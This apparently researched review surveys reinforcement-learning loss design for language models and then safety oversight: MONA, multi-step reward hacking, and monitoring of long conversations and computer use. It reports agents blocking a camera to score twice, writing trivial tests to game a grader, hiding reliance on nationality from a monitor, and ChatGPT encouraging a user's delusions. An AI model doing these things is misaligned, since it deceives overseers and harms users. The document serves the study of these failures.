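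Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". Their code divides by a constant, such as the maximum permitted length, instead of each response's length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with each method. Responses grew longer as rewards rose under both, but under GRPO they kept growing after rewards had started rising more slowly. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter without hurting accuracy. Because both divisions were removed at once, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of either, but the shorter wrong answers are what the length formula predicts.

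Both biases pass the granularity test, but *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the correction makes the gradient estimates more variable.

Another common rule pools all the tokens in a group and divides by their total number. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) object that wrong answers dominate the update if they are longer than correct ones. By the derivation above, though, longer responses should contribute more terms, so this is better seen as a problem of stability than of bias. Dividing by the group's total does bias the update between questions, because those with long responses count for less. Pooling tokens gave higher peak accuracy than averaging within each response in three of four combinations of model and training data, but the gap never exceeded 1.4 percentage points in any of the four.

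### Matching the loss to the reward

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba made a different objection to GRPO. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed the principle that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. Since the reward covers the whole response, they argued, the importance ratio should too. Their method, GSPO, uses

s = (response's probability under the current model / its probability under the old model)^(1/|y|),

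where |y| is the response's length. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If half the tokens in a response have a ratio of 1.1 and the other half have a ratio of 1/1.1, GRPO gives them weights of 1.1 and 0.91. GSPO gives them all a weight of 1, because the ups and downs cancel.

GSPO also clips whole responses. Suppose each of the 1,000 tokens in a correct response has become 0.1% more likely. The geometric mean of the token probability ratios is then 1.001. The Qwen team set GSPO's upper limit at 1.0004, so GSPO drops the whole response from the update. GRPO, with an upper limit of 1.27, would have kept every token.

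The Qwen team compared GRPO and GSPO on a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its internal networks ("experts") for each token. After a single update, about 10% of the experts used for the same response changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO needed a workaround called Routing Replay, which reuses the old model's choice of experts. GSPO trained stably without it and performed better on mathematics and programming benchmarks for the same amount of computation. The team then used GSPO for its latest Qwen3 models.

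GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but learned more efficiently. Zheng, Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that GRPO's token-level estimates are noisy. That is plausible, and they report that adjusting the clipping limits didn't close the gap. But GSPO also discards far more of the responses that have drifted from the current model, which could help for reasons other than less noisy estimates.

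This is a different kind of problem from the length bias. If training updates the same model that wrote the responses, every ratio is 1, and GRPO and GSPO have identical gradients. The choice between them matters only when the data are stale, and the Qwen team mainly objects to noise in the estimate. The length bias exists even with fresh data because it changes the training objective.

### When token-level ratios are good enough

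Five months later, members of the same team explained why a token-level loss can work for a reward on the whole response. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) write each token's ratio as 1 + δₜ. The ratio for the whole response, before GSPO takes its root, is then

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + …,

if the changes are small. A loss that adds up token ratios has the same gradient as the right-hand side, so it is a first-order approximation to the loss for the whole response.

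The approximation gets worse as responses get longer and the data get older. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.1% more likely, the true ratio is 2.7 and the approximation gives 2. If each has become 1% more likely, the true ratio is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11. Small numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model add to the error.

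The Qwen researchers tested this on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. With fresh data, a basic algorithm with token-level ratios was the most stable. With stale data, it needed both clipping and Routing Replay to stay stable. These results weaken the matching principle as a general rule, because a loss over tokens can optimize a reward over responses as long as the model hasn't changed much. The token-level loss in their derivation also leaves out the division by length.

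*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that an ordinary token ratio corrects for the choice of the current token but does not account for whether the current model would have been likely to write the preceding ones. The paper proves that multiplying the ratios from the first token up to the current one gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

### Length bias in GSPO

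GSPO's root brings back the division by length. Its gradient, ignoring clipping, is

s × A × (1/|y|) Σₜ ∇ log π(token t).

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* that the length bias matters more in GSPO than in GRPO. In GRPO, the contributions from correct and wrong answers roughly balance, so they consider its effect on training "not very significant". GSPO clips many more tokens, and developers often set its clipping limits so that it removes more wrong answers than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones.

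When the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was trained under matched conditions, its responses shrank sharply with GSPO but grew with GRPO. Adding a set of harder mathematics problems to the training data made responses grow with GSPO too. The paper's method, LUSPO, multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the 1/|y| in the gradient.

| Model | Average length, GSPO | Average length, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO | AIME 2024, LUSPO |
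|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing the division made responses longer here, but it made wrong answers shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiment. Both results fit the formula. The division favours long wrong answers and short correct ones, so its overall effect depends on which dominate the update.

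LUSPO still uses the root in the ratio itself, which Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticise in *VESPO*. If every token has become 0.1% more likely, the true ratio is 1.1 for a response of 100 tokens and 2.7 for one of 1,000, but GSPO gives both a ratio of 1.001. GSPO therefore makes a smaller share of the necessary correction for longer responses. Using the true ratio would avoid this bias, but its variance grows exponentially with length, so a few responses could dominate the update.

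VESPO's solution is to calculate the true ratio W and then use the weight

W^a × e^(b(1 − W)).

This weight equals 1 when W is 1 and falls smoothly towards zero as W becomes large. For correct answers, Shen and colleagues set a to 2 and b to 3, so the short response in the example gets a weight of 0.89 and the long one gets 0.04. VESPO therefore gives the long response almost no weight, although an exact correction would give it more weight than the short one. *ReSPO* (2026) also reshapes the true ratio, and describes this as accepting some bias in exchange for less variance.

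Shen and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B with increasingly stale data. When a batch is split into more mini-batches, the model has changed more by the time it reaches the last ones. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Mini-batches per batch | GRPO | GSPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 67.3% |
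| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 61.8% |

GSPO's advantage over GRPO disappears once the data are very stale. In a separate test, adding GSPO's length normalisation to VESPO made training collapse after about 350 steps, which supports the criticism of that normalisation. But VESPO's gains were much smaller on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and on Qwen3-8B it only tied with SAPO, which keeps token-level ratios but replaces the hard clipping limits with a smooth curve. How a method limits large ratios may therefore matter as much as whether it computes them per token or per response.

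With four mini-batches per batch, response length under GSPO rose above 3,000 tokens in this study before training collapsed, whereas Liu, Yin and colleagues saw responses shrink. The loss alone isn't enough to predict whether responses will get longer or shorter, because that also depends on the data and on which responses are clipped.

### Turns as the unit for agents

An agent that searches the web or uses other tools works in turns. In each turn, it writes some reasoning and a command, then receives the result. A token is too small to be a decision here, and a whole attempt may contain dozens of good and bad decisions. Much recent research therefore uses the turn as its unit, though methods differ in whether they apply it to the importance ratio, the advantage or both.

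In *Workflow-R1*, Kong, Qu and colleagues (2026) compute a GSPO-style ratio for each turn. They argue that methods covering the whole attempt can't separate good steps from bad ones, but their method has the same problem because it copies one advantage to every turn. It also averages over turns, which recreates the length bias at the level of turns. Each turn in a failed ten-turn attempt gets only a fifth of the penalty it would get in a failed two-turn attempt.

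Token-level ratios can destabilize the training of agents. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2025) examines a failed PPO run in which Qwen2.5-7B was learning to use a search tool. Shortly before step 250, the ratios became highly variable on tokens that only marked the output format. The agent then increasingly broke the required format, its valid tool calls fell sharply, and the run collapsed. Turn-level ratios made training more stable, but the model that estimated advantages was also making large errors, so Li and colleagues added another mechanism to suppress unreliable updates.

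Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked at how a search agent's estimated chance of success changed during 2,048 attempts. In the median case, 89.5% of the variance within an attempt lay between turns and only about a tenth lay within them. Their method, MPO, first calculates an advantage for each turn and then adjusts it for individual tokens:

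token advantage = turn advantage + β × (token's local score − average local score in the turn).

The adjustments add up to zero within each turn. If the turn advantage is 0.3, β is 1 and three tokens have local scores of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, their advantages are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. MPO multiplies these advantages by a ratio for the whole turn, without taking a root of that ratio.

Other methods combine the units differently. *HiDiffTIR* (2026) adds turn-level advantages to an advantage for the whole attempt but keeps GRPO's per-token ratios and its division by length. *TreeHCA* (2026) pairs turn-level advantages with a ratio for the whole attempt, using a variant of GSPO that the Qwen team designed partly for multi-turn training.

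| Method | Unit of the advantage | Unit of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Whole attempt | Turn |
| Li and colleagues | Token, then averaged over the turn | Turn |
| *HiDiffTIR* | Whole attempt and turn | Token |
| *TreeHCA* | Turn | Whole attempt |
| MPO | Turn, adjusted for each token | Turn |

Ren and colleagues' experiments suggest that the unit of the advantage matters more than the unit of the ratio. On the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with MPO scored 48.1%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO. Computing MPO's ratios per token lowered its score to 45.7%, while giving every token in a turn the same advantage lowered it to 41.8%. Each setting had only one training run, but the larger drop is evidence against computing advantages only per turn. Most of the variation in the agent's chance of success was between turns, but the small variation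 within turns was still useful for training.

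## Approval of single steps and plans that span many

In long tasks, a reviewer usually judges one action or message at a time, while ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the agent for results that depend on many. The agent can therefore learn a harmful plan in which every step looks acceptable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking if at least two of the steps are needed for the high return.

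Developers usually respond to reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward. This doesn't work if the AI's plan is too unfamiliar for anyone to recognise as bad. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tried to remove the incentive to form such plans, using a method they call myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA).

### Where an agent's foresight comes from

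In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that an agent can acquire foresight from the training algorithm or from the person who sets the rewards. In ordinary training, later rewards make the earlier actions that led to them more likely. Under MONA, later rewards have no such effect, and the agent's foresight comes from an overseer who approves of actions that seem likely to help later.

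The table shows what each kind of training maximises when the agent chooses action a in state sᵢ.

| Training | Objective |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | r(sᵢ, a) + E[γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …] |
| MONA | rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a) |

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will improve the agent's prospects.

In Camera Dropbox, one of the paper's three test environments, an agent on a small grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in.

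Suppose the intended route takes 5 moves, and blocking the camera and scoring twice takes 15. Without discounting, the returns are 0.95 and 1.85, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the overseer forecasts the return from the next position, assuming the agent will push in only one box. A move towards the hole leaves 4 more moves and scores −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. A move towards the camera leaves 6 and scores −0.01 + 0.94 = 0.93. The agent heads for the hole because the forecast excludes the second point.

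Adding up such forecasts over several steps could reward the wrong plan, as adding up process rewards can, but MONA treats each step as a separate task. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step.

### What the agents learned

The other two environments used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. In the programming environment, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether each was valid and correct, but not on whether together they covered the whole problem.

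With ordinary training, the agent learned to write the same easy test ten times. For one sorting problem, every test used a list already in order, and the agent's code returned the list unchanged. This earned a high reward, but the code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on the thorough tests. The researchers had told the model to program badly because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to the gain in ordinary use.

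In the loan environment, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary.

After ordinary training, the agent's decisions were nearly perfect, which is impossible without using nationality, yet the monitor rarely objected. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the agent did much worse, which confirmed that it relied on nationality. The agent trained with MONA was right about 70% of the time, and changing the nationality made little difference.

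The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, but ordinary training still produced much the same behaviour. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality.

In both language-model environments, the two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first. The multi-step hacks disappeared when it didn't, so these cases pass the granularity test. However, the researchers had designed the environments to produce such hacks. They also tried an auction game in which two agents could collude by taking turns to win at low prices, but the results were inconclusive because ordinary training didn't lead to lasting collusion either.

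In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used data released by DeepMind to calculate how often agents cheated in that environment, then tried a less perfect overseer.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact forecasts | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the published result but don't independently replicate the neural-network training. For the third row, Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak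 evidence that learned approval is safe.

### Why the overseer needs foresight

An agent that considers only its next reward has no reason to walk towards a distant box. In Camera Dropbox, agents without any approval needed a longer planning horizon to complete the task. Farquhar and colleagues also tested intermediate horizons, in which training counts the rewards for the next few steps and relies on the overseer's forecasts for the rest. Agents with longer horizons found the camera trick more often. But when the forecasts contained a lot of random error, a somewhat longer horizon helped agents complete the task, and the researchers could still find a setting that worked well without any hacking.

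The overseer also has to base forecasts on the right kind of plan. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA produces an optimal policy if the approval equals the future return of an optimal policy. This is reassuring when the reward is correct, but in Camera Dropbox the optimal policy for the faulty reward is to block the camera. An overseer who forecast the return from that policy would approve of the first move towards the camera, and even an agent with a one-step horizon would take it. The short horizon therefore protects against hacking only if the overseer withholds approval from plans they don't understand or endorse.

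For the same reason, the approval shouldn't depend on what happens later. In a version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model finish each decision and used its result to score the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality. Using a prediction market to forecast the reward could fail similarly, because traders might correctly expect a high reward without mentioning that the agent would get it by cheating.

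This advice conflicts with the remedy for user ratings given too early, which was to show people the outcome of a chatbot's advice before they rate it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using foresight and dealing with misleading single replies in other ways. The better choice seems to depend on which judgement is easier to distort. A shopper can easily check whether a television has the promised feature, but an overseer can't always tell whether a good-looking result came from a good plan.

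### The costs and remaining failures

MONA usually earns less reward than ordinary training because it doesn't maximise the total. In the loan task, the lost accuracy had depended on using nationality, which the designers didn't want the agent to do. In other tasks, MONA could prevent an agent from discovering an excellent strategy that people wouldn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" in its Go match against Lee Sedol, which baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant.

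MONA can still do better than imitating people. If the approval of an action equals the future return with an expert taking over afterwards, the trained agent's return is at least as high as the expert's, because the agent can choose a better action at each step than the expert would have chosen.

MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming environment, an agent could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this, but the penalty was part of the reward, not of MONA. MONA also doesn't stop a chatbot from flattering a user when it is rewarded for that user's approval.

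The length of a step therefore matters. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to use the largest step that the overseer can judge accurately, provided the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. An agent could carry out a harmful plan within a step that lasted a week without supervision, but if each step were a single mouse click, the overseer would have to forecast the value of a huge number of tiny actions.

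A commenter on the blog post asked whether agents would learn actions that impressed their overseers but accomplished nothing. One of the researchers replied that, for fairly weak agents, an overseer's occasional mistakes should only make the agent inefficient. An agent that opened the wrong page while booking a restaurant could go back at the next step. The reply is less convincing for a stronger agent that can find an overseer's systematic errors, since training would reward the agent each time it exploited them.

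Choosing the action that looks best at every step also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid a harmful plan. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge Richard Ngo's objection, in *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, that an agent might pursue long-term goals even though its training didn't reward them. MONA removes one source of such behaviour, but an agent could still have acquired the goals in some other way.

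### Safeguards in long conversations

Chatbot companies face a similar mismatch when their safeguards check messages one at a time, although the plan may then come from the user instead of the model. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade in long ones. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

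A reviewer could recognise that later answer as unsafe without reading the rest of the conversation. But a test made of single prompts measures only how the model behaves at the start, so developers need long test conversations to discover the decline, even if they still score one reply at a time.

In other cases, single-message safeguards detect the problem repeatedly. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed over a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a user, Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, ChatGPT had encouraged Brooks's delusions of saving the world. OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. Adding up the flags across the conversation should have made the pattern hard to miss, so this part of the problem passes the granularity test.

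Two months after acknowledging the weakness, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company based the test on real situations selected as the most likely to cause failures, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower.

The meaning of 95% also depends on whether it counts conversations or replies. If 95% of difficult conversations contain no unsafe reply, one in 20 contains at least one. If 95% of replies are safe and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has a 64% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. Human judgement adds uncertainty, since the clinicians who scored the models' responses in OpenAI's wider study agreed only 71–77% of the time.

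A request can look harmless until someone reads it alongside earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, sometimes from a different conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes an update for such cases. A specially trained model now writes short "safety summaries" of relevant earlier events, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern.

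| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI published these gains without the starting rates. If they are relative improvements, a rise of 50% could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In over 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note could make ChatGPT too cautious, or not cautious enough, in later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

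### Reviewing many interactions together

Anthropic faced a harder version of this problem when it launched a feature in October 2024 that let its model Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertisers.

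Suppose a tester and a fraudster each request 1,000 clicks, and a classifier gives every click a harm score of 0.01. The two users then have the same average, maximum and total scores. No rule for combining the scores can distinguish the users, because the classifier has already discarded the information needed to do so.

Anthropic's method keeps more of that information. A language model first summarizes each interaction, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens that describe the user's intent and any real-world results. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. It also rates the potential harm and cites specific interactions that human reviewers can check before acting.

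The model is instructed to flag a list of known harms and anything else that looks clearly harmful. Because of the broader instruction, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list. Apart from the activity of known testers, the most harmful behaviour Anthropic had found was a limited amount of advertising spam.

Human raters judged 96% of the interaction summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to assess harm. At those rates, about 20 of 500 summaries would have serious inaccuracies and about 10 would have important omissions. A click farm would probably still be obvious, because the same activity would appear in hundreds of other summaries. A plan that depended on one unusual action would be easier to miss. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on overall patterns reliable in practice, but noted that the reports' quality is harder to measure.

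The click farm only partly passes the granularity test. The evidence is in the same record of interactions, but the reviewer needs a summary of each interaction instead of a harm score. Anthropic therefore uses summaries in addition to classifiers, which remain useful for interactions that are harmful on their own.

### Shorter plans or longer reviews

Shortening the optimiser's horizon can prevent harm that no reviewer would recognise, because training never rewards the agent for setting up that harm. But a shorter horizon also restricts what the agent can learn, and it has no effect on a plan that comes from the user. MONA wouldn't stop someone from using Claude to run a click farm, and it wasn't designed to keep a chatbot's safety training from weakening over a long conversation.

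Lengthening the reviewer's horizon helps with both of those problems without restricting the agent's training. However, the reviewer still has to recognise the harm, and a long review may come too late to prevent it. Developers also have to be careful about rewarding an agent for passing the review. Farquhar and colleagues warn that ordinary training against a monitor can teach an agent to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Their loan experiment isn't good evidence for that mechanism because its penalty was reversed, but it does show that an agent can have an almost clean monitoring record while doing what the monitor is meant to prevent.

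In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for current systems and recommended closer monitoring first. By July 2026, OpenAI had paused internal deployment of a new long-running model after safety incidents. It rebuilt its safeguards to monitor whole trajectories and assess what outcome each sequence of actions was working toward. It also turned the incidents into tests, on the principle that tests should use tasks as long as those in real use. Models that did better on these tests behaved more safely in deployment.

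That result supports longer reviews for failures that people have already seen. The case for a shorter training horizon is stronger for plans that nobody would recognise, but the evidence still comes from two-step tasks and a small grid game.
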